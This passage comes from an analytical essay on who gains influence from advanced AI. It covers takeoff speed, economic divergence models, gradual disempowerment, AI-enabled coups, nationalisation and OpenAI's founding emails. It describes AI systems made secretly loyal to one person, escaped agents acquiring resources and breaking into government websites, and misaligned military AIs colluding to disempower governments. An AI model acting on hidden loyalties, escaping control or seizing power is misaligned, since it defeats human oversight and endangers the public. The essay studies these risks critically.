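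That guess seems too high at the slower end of his range. Suppose the world produces 1,000 ideas a year at ten times the old pace. The leader finds 300 and keeps them secret, its nearest rival finds 100 and does the same, and everyone else publishes the other 600. The leader then gains 200 ideas a year on its rival and needs 15 years to get 3,000 ahead. At a hundred times the old pace, it needs 18 months. Both times would be shorter if the leader's share of the research kept growing.

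Christiano, who had objected to the original argument, agreed that a major country could pull ahead in a gradual takeoff and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government without a war, through lobbying, activism and some trickery, with AI's help.

### Pulling ahead through growth

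Economic gaps between countries could also widen. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, studies two competing economies, one of which starts with a temporary lead in AI. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its gains keep producing further gains, so that the gap widens and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this concerns only resources, so a country could have it without being able, or wanting, to coerce anyone.

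Sytsma's model tracks how much better the leader's AI is, how much more widely its economy uses AI, and how much more hardware it has. People use better AI more, using it produces experience that improves it, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies, invests and catches up. As long as hardware isn't scarce, and both gaps would shrink if left alone, the leader pulls away when

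$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases its use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would otherwise shrink. In one illustration, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are 0.2 a year. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader's advantage grows even though no AI is improving itself. If β were 0.05 and ρ were 0.1, the left side would be 0.005 and the advantage would disappear.

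Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each covering 20 years. In about a fifth, the two economies converged. In 39% to 62%, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. At 100 times the income, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower produced in ten. In the remaining runs, the leader was far from dominant after 20 years, averaging only about 30% richer than the follower, though the gap was still widening.

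These percentages aren't probabilities, because Sytsma drew the inputs evenly from very wide ranges, several of which rest on no data since nothing like AGI has existed. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out alliances and most political reactions. Comparing different kinds of runs is more useful. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% involved what Sytsma counts as an intelligence explosion, in which a gap in AI quality feeds its own growth. In nearly all the others, the leader kept turning extra income into extra hardware. Extreme dominance without an intelligence explosion is therefore possible in the model, but rare.

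Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took an average of about ten years to appear, which few people would call a sudden jump. A country could fall too far behind to catch up while each year's change looked like a continuation of the last.

### Why powerful people have needed everyone else

If none of this happens and several developers and countries stay roughly level, competition between them would give people some protection. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models superintelligences that would take whatever they could from humans. If people can move from one to another, none can take too much without driving them away. Even a monopolist holds back, because it benefits when people keep producing. But both protections seem to depend on people producing something worth having. A superintelligence has little reason to compete for people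 whose work it can do better and more cheaply itself.

The same is true of human rulers and employers. Employers have had to treat workers tolerably because workers could leave or strike. English kings summoned parliaments largely because they wanted consent to new taxes. Governments that fought the First World War needed millions of soldiers, and several gave more people the vote during or soon after the war, though historians disagree about how much the need for soldiers led to this. In each case, people with little individual power had something that powerful people needed.

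AI could weaken these positions one at a time. Once AI does their jobs, workers lose the power to strike and soldiers lose the power to refuse orders. Taxpayers also lose leverage if the government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, because it then loses less when its citizens earn less and has to worry more about offending the companies.

Most people could lose their influence as customers if wages collapsed, because wages are their main source of money. Companies could still sell to each other, to governments and to people who own a lot of capital. An economy can grow quickly by building data centres, power stations and robots that build more of all three, even while ordinary households buy a shrinking share of what it produces.

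Kulveit and colleagues called this process gradual disempowerment in January 2025. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect it to affect the economy, culture and politics together. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. In politics, the state comes to rely on AI and may run efficiently while its citizens take no real part in it. Each change makes the others easier. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, which helps them earn even more. This can all happen without anyone planning it and without the AI rebelling.

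*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, focuses on incentives. Governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Companies offer free laundry because a good employee might otherwise go to a competitor. Once AI does the work, these investments stop paying. The series predicts that companies will replace people from the bottom up, first by freezing entry-level hiring and then through waves of layoffs higher in the organisation. If so, those with the least power to object would lose out first, and senior staff might go along with it until the layoffs reached them.

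Drago and Laine compare such a society to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises a large body of research showing that countries with a lot of oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies and suffer civil wars. A ruler who can sell oil depends less on a productive population.

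Norway, which the series counts among the rentier states, is the obvious counterexample. Wiens (2013) offers an explanation in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, which models the outcome as depending on the institutions a country already has when the money arrives. In the model, leaders whose powers were already limited stay limited, while those who could do as they liked have little reason to accept new limits once they no longer need their citizens' taxes. Norway had a working parliament and an independent civil service long before it found oil.

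This is the best reason to prefer gradual progress. Democracies are now roughly where Norway was before its oil, and a slow takeoff would give them time to strengthen their courts, parliaments and tax systems before the money comes from AI. The comparison is much less encouraging for most people, who live in countries without free and fair elections. It may also be too optimistic about democracies, because oil never replaced Norway's teachers, police officers or clerks. The Norwegian government still needed its people in ways that a government with good enough AI would not.

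### Influence in proportion to wealth

A more hopeful view is that if progress is smooth, influence would stay roughly where wealth is now. This view goes back to a blog post, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014), published five years before Kokotajlo's argument. The post begins with a simple model of an economy in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. In this model, someone with 1% of the world's wealth who reinvests everything would keep at least 1%.

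The real world has never worked like this. Knowing who was wealthy a thousand years ago helps very little in predicting who is wealthy now. Christiano thought this was mostly because the most valuable resource has been people, whom nobody can fully own or control. Parents can't choose their children's values. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income goes to wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. When rich people die, their money passes to heirs or managers who want different things.

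AI could remove each of these obstacles. Owners could build machines that share their own values. If machines do all the work, the owner of 1% of the machines gets 1% of all income instead of 0.3%. An AI manager could carry out its owner's wishes indefinitely, even after the owner's death. Christiano also suggested that machines might win political representation in some countries. Then someone who owned 1% of the machines might in effect have 1% of the votes, and elections would no longer make up for differences in wealth. He called the result a "crystallization of influence", which he found plausible but far from certain.

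Christiano later made a related argument about unaligned AI. In his example, such AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans can copy anything the AI does to gain influence, such as investing, building factories or settling other planets, and they have 99 times the resources and aligned AI to help them. They should therefore keep about 99% of the influence. He called this the strategy-stealing assumption, because in some games a player can use an opponent's best strategy against them.

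The argument depends on nobody having a strategy that others can't copy. A sudden jump makes that assumption false, because the leader can do things nobody else's AI can do. Gradual progress makes the assumption more plausible, though some strategies are hard to copy even then. For example, a group that doesn't care how many people die can threaten to release an engineered virus, and people who do care can't make the same threat convincingly. For the argument to hold, humans would also have to trust their own AI advisers at least as much as unaligned AI can rely on itself.

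*Give AIs a stake in the future* makes a more concrete case for hope, arguing that humans will enter the age of AGI owning all the chips, factories and money, and that early AGIs will still struggle with physical work. AI-run companies could in theory build a separate civilisation in the desert, but they would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from humans. The essay also points out that the American government still governs Apple, even though lawmakers in 1780 could not have imagined such a company.

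This is reassuring about humanity as a whole, but people don't own the factories jointly. A farm labourer in Malawi gains no bargaining power from someone else owning a data centre in Virginia. In the hopeful case, most of the influence goes to people who are already rich.

People who own almost nothing are the clearest losers, but many comfortable people would lose too, because their main asset is their ability to work. A surgeon with a high salary and a large mortgage could end up with less lasting influence than someone who inherited a few apartment blocks. Young people would lose out for the same reason. At present a poor child can study, get a good job and save. If employers no longer need workers, that child can't earn the money to buy assets, and *The Intelligence Curse* warns that today's hierarchy could become permanent.

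Owning a little capital may not help much either. In Christiano's model, people who spend part of their wealth hold a shrinking share of the total, because others reinvest everything. Someone who spends a tenth of their wealth each year loses half their share in about six and a half years, however fast the economy grows. Poor and middle-class people have to spend a larger part of their wealth to live. Most small investors also hold shares through pension or index funds, whose managers usually cast the votes, so these investors would receive dividends from AI companies without helping to decide what the companies' AI does.

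### Growing richer while losing influence

Most people still need not become poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 70 go to wages and 30 to owners of capital. Nine-tenths of the population earn all the wages and own a tenth of the capital, so together they receive 73 units. AI then takes over all the work and raises output tenfold. All 1,000 units now go to owners of capital, so the same nine-tenths receive 100.

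The bottom 90% are 37% richer than before, but their share of income has fallen from 73% to 10%, while the richest tenth has gone from 27 units to 900. If people influence AI by bidding for chips, hiring lobbyists or financing campaigns, their share matters more than the amount they have, because both groups are competing for the same things. The 37% gain is also an average. Anyone in the bottom 90% who had a wage and no capital now has no income, unless the government or somebody else provides one.

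Christiano has made the same distinction. In a passage that *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* quotes, he compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries end up in conflict. He expected AI to increase people's absolute wealth too. The problem, he wrote, is that people also care about their "fraction of influence over the future".

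Rentier states show that people can live comfortably for a long time without having much political power. Many Saudi citizens are well off, but they have no elected national parliament. Sharing AI's income could similarly prevent poverty without giving anyone a say in what AI does. People who live on payments from a government or company that doesn't need them are also badly placed to object to it, because it can reduce their payments.

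People who lose their wages don't immediately lose their political rights, though. They can still vote, sue and demonstrate, and a large group of angry voters can win elections. A democracy that taxed AI heavily and let its citizens decide how to use the money could leave them richer and more influential than they are today. It would have to do this while the owners of AI still needed the state's courts, land and electricity.

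### How the two paths compare

Each path shuts out different people.

| | Sudden jump | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses influence | Nearly everyone outside the leading project, including rival companies, most governments and most billionaires | Mainly people who live on wages, and countries with little capital or few chips |
| How fast | Months, perhaps weeks | Years or decades |
| What the public sees | Very little until the leader acts | Job losses and new fortunes, while elections and laws seem to work as before |
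| Chance to respond | A short one, mostly for the few people who know what is happening | A long one, during which people's bargaining power declines |

A sudden jump threatens people who are powerful today, which gives them a selfish reason to help prevent it. Rival developers, foreign governments and wealthy investors could lose nearly everything to a single winner. Gradual progress may suit many of the same people, because those who own enough capital could gain influence from it. The public would then have to protect itself with fewer rich and powerful allies.

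Gradual progress may leave about as few people in control as a sudden jump would. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, then "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. Whoever sets the values of those AIs would not need other humans. This could happen after a slow and competitive takeoff as easily as after a jump, as long as only a few companies can afford to build the best models. Customers who can switch between companies would still be better off with five than with one, but most people would have no part in choosing the AIs' values.

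The strongest advantage of the gradual path is the chance to respond. In some of Sytsma's simulations, the follower reacts once the leader is five times as rich, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research and expansion. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap within 20 years, medium-strength restrictions prevented it in 6% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 68% of cases without one. The strongest restrictions raised these figures to 12% and 93%. The figures without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so they are imprecise, but the difference is very large. With an intelligence explosion, the strongest restrictions worked about a quarter of the time if the follower imposed them early, and much less often if it waited.

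Jedlička thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate how strongly people would respond. In his reading, they include many feedback loops that make the harm worse and none that limit it, such as people organising against it. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. If enough customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them useless might strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them. Jedlička calls a sudden social break of this kind a "social singularity". It could happen before the technology that people fear arrives, and even if the technology improves smoothly.

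He is right that a forecast without strikes, elections or riots is incomplete. But he doesn't estimate how likely successful resistance is, and an upheaval could just as well concentrate influence. A government frightened by unrest might take emergency powers, put the leading developers under its control and use their AI to watch its opponents. Resistance is also easier to organise against a visible event than against a slow decline. Workers know what they have lost when a company closes their factory, but citizens may not notice that their government has stopped depending on their taxes, particularly if their incomes are rising.

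Gradual progress would therefore give most people more time, and more influence at first, but they would keep that influence only if they used the time to secure rights that don't depend on anyone needing their work. They would have to do this before much of the harm occurred. If they waited, they would have fewer defences against a later jump. A government that had spent ten years replacing its soldiers and officials with AI would be an easier target for an AI-enabled coup than one that still had to persuade people to obey.

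## Who would hold the influence: a company, a government or the AI itself?

If a sudden jump leaves a few people in control of advanced AI, a head of government is more likely to be among them than the head of a company acting alone. Governments already have armies, courts and police, which a company would have to overcome. But a head of government may need a company's AI, so the two could well end up sharing control. All this assumes that the AI does what its controllers want. If it doesn't, the influence may pass to the AI, and the leading developer's advantage is worth much less to the developer's owners.

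### Three things that make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that once AI can replace soldiers, officials and workers, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. They expect the most likely plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They describe three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

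An AI workforce loyal to a single leader helps a head of government most directly. A president could insist that military AI put presidential commands first, whatever the law said, and there would be no soldiers to refuse. Even without robots, AI in government offices could watch opponents, censor the press and produce propaganda until elections no longer threatened the leader. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls this autocratisation and notes that the leader may start out elected or unelected.

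A general might need only some of the drones to do something similar, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. A company head would start inside the company, by using AI to replace staff who might resign or talk to the press. Whoever won could then replace their own supporters with AI too. That could make the regime unusually stable, because its leader would not have to keep generals and police chiefs content, as dictators ordinarily do.

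An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the law or its owner but works for somebody else. The people who train AI are best placed to create one, so this risk factor favours the head of a company. In Davidson and colleagues' account, the company head first replaces human researchers with loyal AI systems, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs its successors to be secretly loyal too. No other human needs to know, and the army eventually buys one of these systems.

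A president or general who buys AI rather than developing it would need an accomplice inside the developer to do the same. They are more likely to be victims, since the weapons they command might obey someone else at the critical moment. One reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* was just as worried about hackers, who might get the same result by altering the training code or impersonating a trusted leader.

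Exclusive access is the risk factor most closely tied to a sudden jump. If one project's AI is far better than everyone else's, whoever controls access to it can get help that nobody else has with planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. A company head starts with this control and could restrict access in the name of security or productivity. A head of government could gain control by classifying the model, and a general by running the classified programme. In the extreme case, one person has millions of superintelligent systems working on how to seize power, with no human engineers involved who might warn the public.

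Exclusive access also makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. A company head could use the best AI to hide a loyalty that weaker systems can't detect, and a president could ask it which military systems would be most useful in a coup. Loyal AI soldiers could arrive without any jump, while several companies still had similarly capable AI. But after a jump, the people who might expose or resist a coup would have much worse AI than the people planning it.

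That would be a change from the present, when AI helps both sides. Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but that activists also use it to organise and hold governments to account. Activists can do this because good AI is widely available.

The argument that AI could enable a coup is weakest on deployment. A general can't misuse robot soldiers that the army hasn't bought, and armies often test weapons for years. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition could rush their deployment. Without robots, a plotter would still need to stop human soldiers from intervening, which would be harder for a company head than for a president who already commands them.

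### Where the 23% comes from

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by a writer who uses the name nonplus, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and people have solved the alignment problem. Someone who was sure superintelligence would arrive but gave alignment only a 50% chance would lower the figure to about 11.5%, and would then have to add the risk that the AI itself takes control.

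The limit of 25 people is strict. The ten-member committee left in charge in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would count as extreme concentration, but a ruling party with a few hundred influential members would not, even if it shut out everyone else.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. One of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Its ruler would need AI good enough to dominate other countries and to replace the ruler's own officials and soldiers, but would not need a coup at home. The large American lead over China in chips makes this route less likely. An autocracy could still overtake the democracies if it stole the leading models and built data centres faster, or if only the democracies slowed down.

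The other main route is an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. The company has the AI, while the head of government has the armed forces, legal authority and the power to call off investigations. This route looks easier at present because it doesn't require anyone to overtake the leading company. The alliance might begin without any plan to seize power, because a president who wants to win an election and a company head who wants government contracts and light regulation already have reasons to help each other.

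The routes in which a company leader holds power alone add up to about 8%. The figure is low mainly because nonplus thinks a company would have to get past its own government. But it is still about a third of the total, and it leaves out the risk from company leaders sharing power in the alliance.

These numbers are one person's judgement. nonplus explains that they combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The model can help its author avoid contradictions, but it adds no evidence about how presidents or companies behave. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a lot. If a route needs four things to happen, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 13% chance. If each has a 70% chance instead, the route has a 24% chance, and few people can reliably tell a 60% political risk from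 a 70% one.

The ranking of the routes is therefore more useful than the total. The ranking depends largely on the claim that a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Recent events can help test that claim.

### Would a government restrain a company?

In early 2026 the American government tried to punish Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. They were arguing about who may use advanced AI and for what, and deciding that is a large part of having influence.

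President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The court called the record supporting these actions "slim".

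Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the California court temporarily blocked the designation as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a Washington appeals court declined in April to pause a related designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

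In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). But she didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the trade publication MeriTalk reports that it had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. Even after a ruling in Anthropic's favour, Emil Michael, a senior official, insisted that the designation still stood, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

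The dispute leaves little doubt that a government can hurt a leading developer. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue. But it kept competing despite the measures, and in November it released a model that scored higher than any of October's leading models. To stop a company permanently, a government would have to take its chips or shut down its data centres, and courts might well block that too.

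The dispute is weaker evidence that governments will use their power to keep companies from becoming too strong. It was over Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Both could help a head of government hold on to power, because autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might disobey and mass surveillance can find opponents before they organise. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power.

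The Pentagon's position had some merit, though. Few people would want a private company to set an elected government's military policy, and "all lawful purposes" would have left the limits to the law. But lawmakers wrote much of that law when watching everyone would have taken an enormous number of human analysts.

The Pentagon could also drop Anthropic because other developers were only a few months behind. After a sudden jump, the leading developer might have no adequate substitute. The government would then have to accept that company's conditions or compel it to drop them, and would have a much stronger reason to compel it than it had in 2026. A company that expected this might offer the president a deal first.

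Other official pressure in 2026 did little to limit the companies. On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a set of commitments at the White House, and Trump signed them too. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises the commitments as self-regulation endorsed by the president. They were only "morally binding", and no public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions. By then, every developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon. The administration had been much tougher on a company that wouldn't cooperate than on companies whose AI had escaped their control.

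Officials may not notice in time that a company has pulled ahead. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company didn't give even a partial public account until the end of July. Görgen adds that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year, and that the company didn't notice at first. If a developer can miss what its own systems are doing on government websites, officials without regular access to the company are unlikely to know how far ahead it is.

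Speed would make all of this harder. Anthropic got a temporary order within weeks, but Lin's August ruling came six months after the first measures against the company. During an intelligence explosion, a court that took that long to rule against a company or a president might be unable to enforce its decision.

So nonplus's 8% estimate for companies acting alone may be too low, since it assumes the government would notice and want to act. The same events make an alliance between a company and a head of government look more likely. The administration had strong ways to reward companies that cooperated and punish those that didn't, and a private agreement between the two needs no outside approval.

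### What nationalisation would change

A government that feared a company's power could take over the company. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay about companies overpowering nations, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The executive branch might decide in detail what goals the most advanced AI has and which models a company may release. Shareholders could keep their shares and profits but lose most of their influence.

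Government control would take power away from the company head but might not give it to many other people. It would also remove a company's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon and sue when the government punished it. A government laboratory director who said no would probably lose the job, and the government would keep the model.

*AI-enabled coups* includes a short story in which nationalisation concentrates power in someone nobody had worried about. In 2030 the American government puts all frontier AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, so he orders his AI workforce to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation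 has AI good enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

The story uses all three of Davidson and colleagues' risk factors, and Reeves needs the government's help with each. The government gives him exclusive access by shutting out competitors, then buys the weapons he has corrupted. He is neither an elected politician nor the owner of a company. The story makes his task look easy, but a real nationalised project could have the same problem. The president would control it only if someone could check what its director was doing, and the director might have the only AI capable of checking.

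Nationalisation could still be better than a private monopoly. Voters can remove a president, and a legislature can cut off a project's money, whereas a company head may answer only to shareholders. Much depends on who can inspect the project and stop it. If only the president's office can, the president gets the alliance with a leading company that nonplus fears, without having to bargain for it. If legislators, courts and several agencies can too, more people have a say than before nationalisation.

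People in other countries get little protection either way. As another reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, even an AI project under honest democratic control leaves out everyone outside that democracy. For the United States, that is about 96% of humanity. An American voter may have good reason to prefer a national project to a company, but someone in Brazil can't vote in American elections and might have had more influence as a paying customer of several competing companies.

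### If the AI is not aligned

Presidents, generals and company heads gain influence from AI only if it obeys them. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. These researchers think a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would obey none of these leaders. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals of its own, and that these will very likely be the wrong goals. They expect the result to be human extinction. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a company or a government builds superintelligence first.

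The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe OpenAI's escaped agents acquiring resources and choosing leaders. This was a serious loss of control over individual systems, but the agents never took over the company or the development of its next model. Stronger AI might do so, or developers might learn from these failures and prevent it.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the incidents seriously but doubts that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force, because he thinks seizing hard power is much more difficult than many people suggest. His doubt is most convincing when the AI has only some hacked computers and no weapons, and less so if an army has already given it control of drones. Cotra worries about the second situation. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies were both badly misaligned,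 they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

A human coup could also put misaligned AI in power. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would prevent one, it might be the best available outcome. Another participant replied that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. Plotters have to trust the AI to act for them, and they can't easily use people to supervise it, because most people oppose the coup.

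The same discussion raised the possibility that the AI would leave the new ruler in place for a while, because a human leader is useful in international politics. The ruler would believe the coup had worked, and so would everyone else. A ruler who depends on AI for every report and every soldier has no independent way to find out who is really in charge. This makes it hard to sort possible futures neatly into human and AI control.

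AI could also gain most of the influence gradually, without seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect decision-makers who keep relying on humans to lose out to those who switch to AI. Influence might then be spread across many competing automated companies and agencies, with no single human or AI holding it.

### What a lead is worth

If the leader's AI is misaligned, the AI, rather than the people who built it, holds the ninefold edge in the earlier example. A rival who steals the model gets an AI with the same goals, so diffusion doesn't necessarily return influence to humans. The most valuable thing a lead can still provide is time to work on alignment before anyone catches up. Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves developers with less room for this work, so the close competition that protects people from a single company can make misalignment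 more likely.

A large lead can make caution the better choice even for a developer that cares only about its own influence. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer well ahead of its rivals has a 90% chance of finishing first if it rushes, but only a 20% chance that its AI will be aligned. Its chance of finishing first with AI it can control is 18%. Now suppose it uses part of its lead to work on safety, which lowers its chance of finishing first to 60% but raises its chance of alignment to 70%. Its chance of finishing first with AI it can control rises to 42%.

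Now suppose the lead is narrow, so that the developer has a 55% chance of finishing first if it rushes and only 10% if it is careful. Rushing gives it an 11% chance of gaining control and care gives it 7%, so a selfish developer will rush. But if its rivals are also rushing, each with a 20% chance of aligning its AI, the chance that any humans stay in control is 20% if the developer rushes and 25% if it is careful, so its interests now conflict with everyone else's.

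An agreement could remove the conflict. If every developer took the same care and their chances of finishing first didn't change, the chance that the developer with a narrow lead gained control would rise from 11% to about 39%, and the chance that some humans stayed in control would rise from 20% to 70%. But the developers would have to believe that rushing was this dangerous. A developer that thought its own AI was almost certain to be aligned would see the agreement mainly as a threat to its lead.

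## How have people worried about AI risk affected who is in front?

People who feared AI helped create the three companies with the best models at the end of 2026. One founder of DeepMind, which is now the centre of Google's AI research, considered AI the greatest risk of the century. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disputes with its leaders over safety and access. Each group hoped for a safer outcome but also added a competitor.

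### Someone other than Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funded AI safety research, was an early investor in DeepMind. He later made one of the first investments in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Few of DeepMind's early internal messages are public, so it is hard to tell how far Legg's fears shaped the company's plans.

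Much more is known about OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made years of its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

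A month later Altman suggested who should govern it. The aim was to empower individuals, which he called the "distributed version of the future". But five people would decide when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who became a major funder of AI safety. Musk replied, "Agree on all". If OpenAI had succeeded completely under this plan, control would have passed to five people, well below the limit of 25 that nonplus uses for extreme concentration.

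The founders also expected OpenAI to become secretive. In January 2016, three weeks after its launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI research away could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the company's leading scientist, agreed in part. If takeoff was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to its goal, but that openness was useful for recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

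Musk's fear that one company would control AI became a reason to bid up pay for the few people who could build it. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's new staff huge counteroffers, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another founder, to pay whatever it took to recruit people. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

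### The "AGI dictatorship" emails

OpenAI was formed to stop one company from getting too far ahead in AI, but by 2017 its founders were planning to take a large lead themselves. They had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July, Sutskever wrote to Musk that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to, among other things, have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, they had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

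A nonprofit could not easily raise that much, so the founders began negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to own 50% to 60% of it. In an email on 13 September he said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Once the board grew to 16 members, he would have about 25% of the influence, which he called his minimum.

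A week later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to nearly accept a structure that could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, so they argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

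They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They criticised themselves for letting the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions and for not having thought seriously about what success would mean for the world. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying.

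OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while fighting Musk in court, and in the heading accused him of demanding "absolute control". That phrase is harsher than Musk's own description of a stake that would shrink as the board grew. The letter is better evidence than the heading because it was written at the time, for at most four readers.

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after failing to persuade his colleagues to merge it into Tesla. OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019. In March 2023 Musk founded a competitor, xAI, so despite the effort to keep AGI out of his hands, he ended up running another company that was trying to build it.

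Brockman had tried to set limits on the race. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email he proposed developing custom chips, building a massive data centre and increasing staff from about 40 to 900 in four years.

### Who should have access to AGI

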